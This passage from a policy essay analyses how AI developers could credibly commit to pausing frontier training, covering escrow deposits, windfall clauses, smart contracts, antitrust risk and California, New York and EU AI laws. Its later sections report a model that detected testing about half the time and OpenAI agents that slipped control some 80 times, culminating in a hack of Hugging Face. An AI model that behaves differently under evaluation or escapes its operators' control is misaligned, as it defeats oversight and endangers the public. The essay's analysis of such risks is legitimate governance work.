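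That is awkward for a commitment device, whose purpose is to secure performance. The Illinois money was also formally part of a purchase price, so calling a penalty something else may not make it enforceable. The parties also cannot agree not to object. Akin Gump's *Parties Cannot Waive California's Prohibition on Unenforceable Penalties* describes a borrower who had given up his right to challenge an agreed sum and still got the judgment against him set aside.

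Developers could make the clause more likely to be enforced by having the sum grow with the length of the forbidden training run and by recording how they estimated their losses. Courts are suspicious of a clause that charges the same for a small breach as for a large one. Enforcement would still be slow. The Illinois buyers sued in February 2006, and the appeals court ruled in December 2013, according to Masuda Funai's *Freedom of Contract Goes Too Far*. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

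### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit held by a third party, called an escrow, at least ensures that the money for a penalty is available. Each developer pays in at the start and gets its money back if it keeps the agreement. The deterrence condition requires a deposit at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If a secret training run would bring in $5 billion, the deposit must be at least $50 billion at a 10% chance of detection, $10 billion at 50%, and about $5.6 billion at 90%.

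Locking up that much money is expensive. If a company pays 10% a year for its capital and the deposit earns 4%, a $10 billion deposit costs it $600 million a year. An auditor who raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90% would cut the required deposit to $5.6 billion and its annual cost to about $330 million, saving each company around $270 million a year.

False accusations mean the deposit must be larger, because only the extra chance of losing its money by cheating deters a company. If honest companies have a 5% chance of wrongly losing the deposit and cheats have a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit must be $5 billion divided by 0.45, or about $11 billion. Each honest company would then lose more than $500 million on average through error.

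The rule against penalties could stop the deposit from deterring cheating. If the rivals can prove a loss of only $5 billion, and a court releases only that much of the $10 billion deposit, a cheat with a 50% chance of detection expects to pay $2.5 billion, half of what it gains. In a California case discussed in the Daily Journal, a seller could not keep a supposedly non-refundable deposit because the property had resold for more than the original price. By the same reasoning, a rival whose profits had grown despite the breach might struggle to claim anything.

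The parties also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. Rivals who stand to collect it have a reason to make false accusations. Sending it to charity removes that motive, but the payment then compensates nobody and looks even more like a penalty.

Escrow accounts are routine in business. No frontier developer has announced that it has put up a deposit against a promise to hold back.

### Contracts with an auditor or a supplier

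Instead of contracting with each other, developers could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, as in Alaga and Schuett's mutual-auditor scheme, although competition law may treat matching contracts as a single agreement. If a developer broke its contract, the auditor would be the one entitled to sue, but it would have lost almost nothing. The contract would be more useful if it let the auditor act without a court, such as by telling its other clients about the breach or instructing the escrow holder to pay. Developers already hire outside evaluators, but a contract giving an auditor these powers is still only a proposal.

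Suppliers can also act without a court, because developers need chips and electricity to train frontier models. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the press release did not include this condition and that it is unclear whether the contract does. The programmer Simon Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

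SpaceX and Anthropic have disclosed an ordinary exit clause in their Colossus lease. SpaceX reported in its stock market filing that either company could end the deal, then worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice, according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares these terms with those in Anthropic's October filing. By then the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither company could give notice before January 2027.

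SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year by cutting off Anthropic's access to its data centres, which gives it a strong reason to overlook a breach. It also competes with Anthropic, so it might invoke a safety clause for the wrong reasons. A condition tied to an independent auditor's finding would be harder to abuse than one that depends on Musk's judgment. Every large supplier would need the same condition, though, or the developer could move its work elsewhere during the notice period. These conditions wouldn't constrain a company that owns its data centres. Chipmakers could refuse to deliver more chips to it, but they can't take back chips they have already sold.

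### Reducing the prize for winning

Developers could also promise to give away part of the winnings. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies commit in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The share would rise with a company's profits relative to the output of the world economy:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits within this band to donate |
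|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion on the second band and $464 billion on the third. The total, $488 billion, is just under 10% of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the idea to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. In that model, a leading company that knows its rivals' abilities chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by its "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity, e, is how bad the company considers a rival's victory, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. If companies pledge a share τ of the prize, and d is how bad they consider the donations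 on the same scale, enmity falls to:

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the companies pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (d = 0.2), enmity falls to 0.44, safety rises to 0.45, and the chance of disaster falls to 55%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 and the loser's from 0.05 to about 0.23, so both have a reason to sign.

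Under the same formula, a donation of just under 10%, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' example, lowers the chance of disaster only from 75% to 73%. If the companies place no value on the causes (d = 1), the pledge doesn't change enmity, because it shrinks the winner's prize and what everyone stands to lose in a disaster by the same proportion. In this model, the clause makes the race safer only if the companies care where the money goes. Paying it to the losing companies might work better on selfish rivals, though competition authorities would question the arrangement.

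Bova and colleagues suggest making the clause an assurance contract that every competitor must sign. They also find that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about creative accounting.

*The Windfall Clause* argues that American directors can lawfully promise to give away part of any enormous future profits, because courts judge the promise by its expected cost when the company makes it, and in 2019 profits on that scale were a remote possibility. The argument weakens as they become more likely. No frontier developer has announced signing a Windfall Clause.

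### Contracts that run as programs

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can alter it. The parties put money into the program, which pays out when a coded condition is met. Sun, Crapis and colleagues point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that people already use cryptographic devices of this kind with millions to billions of dollars at stake.

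Such a program could hold a developer's deposit and pay it out as soon as the auditor sent a digitally signed report of a breach. This would make payment more certain. Suppose an auditor detects half of all breaches and the courts collect the money in half of those cases. A developer that cheats then has a 25% chance of losing its deposit, so offsetting a $5 billion gain takes a $20 billion deposit. With automatic payment, the chance rises to 50% and $10 billion is enough. A court could still order the recipient to return the money if it considered the forfeit a penalty.

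The program cannot detect a breach on its own because it reads only what is on the ledger or what someone sends it, and a secret training run in a data centre appears in neither. If the auditor misses the run, the program returns the deposit to the party that broke the agreement.

Binding commitments can also help one party exploit another. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to letting that player commit first. In an example from *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), one of several competing popsicle sellers can charge the buyer the full price by committing first to a strategy that depends on the other parties' commitments. A developer could similarly bind itself to keep racing unless its rival accepted a much longer pause than its own. Rivals would be safer if they all committed at the same time and none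 could make its terms depend on the others' commitments.

A newer proposal applies automatic enforcement to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking and paying for things. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes confining an agent to a sealed environment called the Airlock. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action complies with the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, with a €2,000 budget and a €300 fee in escrow. The agent cannot overspend, and it collects the fee only after proving that it has made the bookings and that the visa has been granted. Unlike a smart contract, which governs what happens on its blockchain, the Airlock also controls actions such as sending a passport to a consulate.

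Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and machine-checked proofs, but so far only for one agent under one contract. The parties no longer need to trust the agent, but they must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. If a condition requires judgment, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties appoint an expert in advance and accept its verdict as true. A release condition such as "safe enough to resume training" would also need an expert, and choosing one would restart the dispute the contract was meant to settle.

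The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other way to act. An Airlock could stop an agent from starting a forbidden training run on the computers it controls, but the company that owns the agent could start the run elsewhere.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the commitment into the chips. An owner could irrevocably commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, and the chips could prove this to other parties. Two rivals could each commit on condition that the other did, and promise to renew well before the commitment expired, so that a failure to renew would give warning. This would close part of the gap that smart contracts leave, because the chips that do the training would enforce the rules. But a developer with enough ordinary chips could still train on those.

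## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Developers that sign a contract to pause together may break antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Courts would then refuse to enforce the contract, and the developers could face worse consequences. The government could sue them or, for the most serious violations, prosecute them, and customers could claim three times their losses.

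### Why a credible pause looks like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or limit what they sell. Its members face much the same choice as the players in the two-developer table. They all gain if everyone cuts production, but each gains more by secretly producing at full capacity while the others cut back. A cartel therefore needs the same things as a shared pause, including a clear commitment, a way to detect cheating and a punishment for it.

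A plaintiff has to prove that the companies had an agreement, and these features are evidence of one. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that whatever makes a pause effective also helps prove its existence and terms. A signed commitment shows that the companies agreed. If each must notify the others of a failed test, they are exchanging information about unreleased products. Inspection reports record what each company promised to do, and a penalty clause shows that the members meant to make competing expensive. A vague understanding would leave less evidence, but rivals would also have less reason to rely on it.

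The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's September model can keep to a slowdown without any agreement, but they may need to talk before they start. American law lets companies react to each other's public moves, but if they discuss what to do next, they risk turning lawful parallel behaviour into an illegal agreement.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in its analysis of pacing agreements. In most cases judges apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning a court rules against them without asking whether they had a good purpose or did any damage. These include agreements to fix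 prices, divide markets or restrict output.

A shared pause limits what developers produce, so it could fall into the per se category. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limit on the number of football games its members could televise. The Court said that it ordinarily condemns such limits on output per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It instead applied the rule of reason because teams cannot hold games without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the restriction down.

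AI developers would struggle to use that exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help. They could instead argue that judges know too little about this kind of agreement to condemn it automatically. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule for that reason, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the ruling, a defendant can argue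 that an agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. The usual argument for pacing, that competition pushes developers to cut safety work, is very close to the one the engineers made.

A good cause is not a defense in a per se case either. Holland & Knight cites *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which lawyers refused to take new court-appointed cases until Washington, D.C. raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott per se illegal, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would give poor defendants better representation.

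Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mainly on people who have no dealings with the developers. That hope is reasonable, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh it against years of litigation. Developers would have a better defence if they agreed only to invest together in safety research and each set its own timetable, though this would leave every developer free to race. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view such an agreement very differently from a promise to slow down collectively.

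### How the risk depends on the design

Developers take little legal risk by pausing independently, because Section 1 requires an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories, because their similar behaviour did not in itself suggest a conspiracy. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were independent decisions, so neither should violate Section 1.

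The legality of conditional promises is less clear. If Anthropic's competitors stopped in response to its conditional statement of June, a plaintiff could argue that they had accepted an offer. Felstead sees a similar difficulty in OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a safety-conscious rival. The rival would have to consent, and the resulting agreement could break the law by limiting what OpenAI produces.

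Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. But if one developer's failed test obliges the others to stop, the contracts together restrict output much as a single agreement would. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion would strengthen the case for the rule of reason. But Alaga and Schuett think that whoever ends the pause will need some discretion, which is hard to combine with such tests. The developers could lower the risk further by each pausing only when its own model failed, but then their rivals would carry on.

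A formal agreement between developers carries the most antitrust risk, because they directly promise each other to limit research, development or sales. In his September essay, Amodei suggests coordinating on capability checkpoints, training compute, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, all areas in which developers compete.

Encouragement from the White House, such as its Accord, would probably not shield AI companies from antitrust liability for agreeing to slow down. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price pointed out that federal officials knew about their programme. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

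European law poses a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" among those it prohibits. Regulators do not have to prove a formal agreement. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the European Commission's acting head of competition, speaking about pricing algorithms, said that a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. The treaty exempts some agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but a pause that delays new models would not easily qualify.

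### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his first pacing essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) calls the case *Buist v. Anthropic*.

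The complaint traces the alleged coordination to the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, but says that most of it took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with proposals Amodei had made that day. The alleged harm is that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their models more slowly than they would under competition.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. This concession is sensible because American law generally protects competitors that lobby the government together.

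If the four companies agreed to slow down, the plaintiffs can rely on the Supreme Court's hostility to limits on output. Proving the agreement will be harder. The executives answered one another in public, which is more than the *Twombly* plaintiffs could show, but praising an essay is different from promising to follow it. Even if Amodei committed Anthropic to slowing down, its rivals may have promised nothing in return. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, even though Anthropic has announced two new models since they sued. To do that, they must estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement.

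Press coverage up to early December mentions no ruling in the case, and the plaintiffs still need a court to certify their proposed class. Even so, the suit shows how much companies could owe for a real agreement to slow down. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, their $200 million loss would be tripled to $600 million in damages.

This liability also weakens the companies' incentive to hold back. In the version of the two-developer game with a lapsing penalty, a developer should hold back if it is more than two thirds confident that its rival will too. Suppose the expected antitrust liability lowers each developer's payoff for holding back together by 0.25, from 3 to 2.75. The required confidence then rises to 80%. If the liability lowers that payoff by 0.5 or more, holding back is never the better choice.

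### What the agencies could offer

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, could reduce this uncertainty by explaining which agreements they would not challenge. They published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024.

In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had issued nothing by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Felstead says that several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI developers. The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines by early December. The Justice Department issued a memo on corporate use of AI on 3 December, but it creates no new legal obligations. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate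 use of AI*, describes it as advice on companies' own controls and compliance programmes.

Restoring the old guidelines would do little to protect a shared pause. They contained "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would presume lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered joint research that left at least three independent rivals doing similar work. A pause meant to stop every frontier developer from racing would fall outside both zones. Felstead instead wants new guidelines that specify when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

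Officials have shown more interest in updating a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. Under it, companies could share technical information about threats, such as attack signatures, without much antitrust risk. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the administration was considering updating it to deal with AI. No frontier developer had yet asked to meet him, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. An updated statement could make it safer for developers to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 approach does not settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

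Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had given Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter may still be worth having, since that one lasted 39 years, but a developer cannot count on keeping it.

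Guidance and letters only describe how the agencies plan to use their own powers. They may influence a judge, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue. A letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids them to try. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the panel itself, and it does not say how many people replied, so the result is only a rough indication of expert opinion.

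### Partial protection and a narrow exemption

Congress has already relaxed antitrust law for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss, which would reduce the $600 million in the example above to $200 million. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks.

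The Act probably would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a party's products. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a demonstrated risk, last for a limited time and are open to review. Courts would then no longer condemn such a pause automatically, but the developers would still have to defend it under the rule of reason, and they could lose under *Professional Engineers*.

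An exemption would go further by taking certain conduct outside antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does this for companies that share information about cyber threats or help each other counter them. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI. It would let companies exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or reduce the risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

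Felstead thinks the draft has considerable merit. It would cover several parts of a shared pause, including the tests and the notice to other developers. It is less clear that a promise to stop training counts as "assistance", so a bill meant to permit pauses should explicitly cover such promises.

### Whom an exemption would protect

Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part in the companies' talks, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

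Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks the companies want barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

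AI Central explains that a company helping to set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a rival's model passes it. Leading companies could choose tests that suit their own systems, or demand evaluations that only a rich company can afford.

An antitrust exemption would protect the leaders from competition mainly if every newcomer had to meet their standard, so Ferguson has good reason to worry about combining an exemption with regulation. If only the leaders slow down, smaller developers get time to catch up, though customers may still lose because the leaders are competing less with each other. Amodei wants smaller companies exempt from new legislation, which partly answers Ferguson's concern, but a challenger would lose that exemption just as it reached the frontier.

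Felstead supports a narrow exemption but agrees that regulators are right to distrust agreements between competitors. He wants conditions that stop companies from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei had asked for in public.

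Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed a federal framework for safety but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

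Altman and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Existing law probably allows developers to share incident reports, test each other's models and admit outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Amodei said that only some forms of coordination would need government support. The clearest example is an agreement on how fast to advance.

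### A legal duty to stop

The antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at a specified threshold, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation to an exemption, arguing that the major developers have shown they will not put safety first on their own.

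A statute would also apply to companies that refuse to cooperate. An antitrust exemption would let willing rivals agree on a pause, but a developer that wanted to keep racing could decline to sign.

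## Laws that bind every developer

A law applies whether or not the developer agrees to it, and a company that breaks the law because its rival did so first still owes the fine. If the fine is large enough, obeying the law is the better choice whatever the rival does, so each developer needs to trust the enforcer more than it needs to trust its rival.

Obeying a statute also doesn't put a developer behind rivals under the same law. If the law makes all of them wait for the same two months, none of them overtakes another. Foreign rivals can still gain ground, though. An American statute cannot make Alibaba wait unless Alibaba wants something that American law controls, such as American customers or chips.

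### Disclosure, audit and permission

Laws on frontier AI differ in strength. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. An audit rule requires the developer to let outsiders check its work. A permission rule lets an authority decide whether the developer may proceed, either by licensing a model in advance or through the power to order the developer to stop.

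The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how these rules differ. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that OpenAI released it even after the testers said they could not establish whether it was safe. A disclosure rule would have obliged OpenAI to follow its own framework for such cases. An audit rule would have put the testers' doubts into a formal report. Only a permission rule would have let someone other than OpenAI decide on the release, and the outcome would still have depended on whether the law required proof of danger to block the release or proof of safety to allow it.

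### Where the existing laws stand

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. New York's RAISE Act is also a disclosure rule. The European Union's AI Act combines duties to test and disclose with a power to take models off the market.

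The table compares them. The thresholds count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Law | Covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
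| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same group | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

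SB 53 also covers developers' in-house use of their own models, which few other devices do. The bill's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, provides for large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from that use. But according to the digest, both these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymized, aggregated incident data, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A rival deciding whether to stay paused would learn from it only that incidents had occurred, perhaps a year earlier, and not which developers were involved.

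In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines. Enforcement starts with a requirement that developers register with the state, which WXXI News reported in October 2026 would take effect in November.

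Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which passed in 2026 and requires audits from 2028. California has so far legislated mainly about the auditors. Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Under an earlier version, analysed by a California Assembly committee, a state agency would designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". They could check whether a model complied with state law or met an advanced safety standard. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

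Neither McNerney's announcement nor CIO Dive mentions a requirement that developers hire one of these auditors, so SB 813 does little to bind anyone yet. Its practical value is that qualified auditors will already exist if a legislature later makes audits compulsory.

Of these laws, only the EU AI Act has a permission rule, which covers selling models but not training them. A provider doesn't need a licence to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce its risks. If that fails, the Commission can restrict the model's sale or order the provider to withdraw it. The procedure starts with requests for information, so a large fine in the first four months would have been surprising.

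An American company that lost access to the European market could still train its next model at home. The Act's duties also depend largely on whether a developer places a model on the European market, so a developer that keeps its best system for internal research may not be subject to them.

### When a company's promise becomes a legal duty

Before SB 53, a developer that broke its safety framework risked criticism, resignations and perhaps lost customers. The law makes failing to comply with the framework a violation. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million. The statute also prohibits materially false statements about how a company follows its framework, so the attorney general can use a company's public assurances as evidence in a lawsuit.

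SB 53 does not specify how much a developer must promise, however. A company's framework must explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, but it need not include a pledge to pause. The company may also change the framework and drop a promise, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. This requirement would have helped in the earlier dispute over Anthropic's ASL-4 promise, where outsiders had to compare versions line by line.

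Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law allows such a change if the company explains it. Anthropic had in any case published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can therefore keep its legally required framework modest and make more ambitious promises in a voluntary document, where they are easier to drop.

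Making promises enforceable also gives lawyers a reason to weaken them. A company that fears penalties will prefer "We expect to consider external input" to "We will not release the model until an outside evaluator confirms the safeguards," because the first is much harder to enforce. Somewhat less ambitious promises may be worth accepting if companies keep them, but a legislature can limit the weakening by specifying what a framework must contain.

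It could also delay changes, so that a weaker limit took effect only 90 days after publication and never applied to a model already in training. Rivals would have three months' warning, and a developer could not weaken its rule immediately after an inconvenient test result. Under SB 53, rivals may not learn of a change until 30 days after the developer makes it.

### Eleven minutes of revenue

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about 11 minutes at that rate. The penalty in New York for a repeated violation is $3 million, or about 34 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be $1.41 billion, or 11 days of revenue and about 1,400 times California's maximum.

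Under the standard deterrence condition, SB 53 would deter only a breach worth less than $1 million to the company, even if detection were certain. If a court treated each day of a forbidden 90-day training run as a separate violation, the penalties would total $90 million, which is still only 17 hours of revenue.

The EU's maximum fine also falls short, although it looks more serious. In the earlier example, deterring a secret training run worth $5 billion required a $10 billion penalty, given a 50% chance of detection. The EU maximum is about a seventh of that. The Act also bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company's revenue has quadrupled since then, 3% of the old figure is 0.75% of the new one, or less than three days of revenue.

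Banning sales of a product can cost a company much more than a fine. A company with $47 billion in annual revenue loses about $129 million each day it can sell nothing, so an 11-day ban on all sales would cost it about as much as the EU's maximum fine. A ban on one model costs less if customers can use an older one. The cost grows for as long as the ban lasts, and the authority does not have to estimate in advance what the breach was worth. A stop order also removes the gain from racing, which a fine does not.

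Even small fines can deter developers. A finding that a developer broke its own safety framework would help private plaintiffs, and shareholders in a listed company could ask why its public statements were wrong. A board may worry more about these consequences than about a $1 million fine. But they depend on the state discovering the breach, and it is not yet clear how hard California will look for breaches.

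### California against OpenAI

California's largest action against a frontier developer seems to rest on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July hack of Hugging Face. Press reports of the complaint mention public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but they don't mention SB 53. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

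California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested any of these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. It said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

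Bonta probably chose the older laws because of what a judge can order under them, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports, and he also seeks $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the fines would total $200,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, so with millions of users the total could be enormous.

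OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit as a point about incentives. If a court makes one developer spend months on secure testing while its rivals carry on, that developer alone bears the burden of restraint. Rivals may tighten their own testing to avoid the next lawsuit, but they decide how much to do. A court also rules on a past incident, so it can punish recklessness more easily than it can set a common pace for all developers.

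### The attempt to freeze development in court

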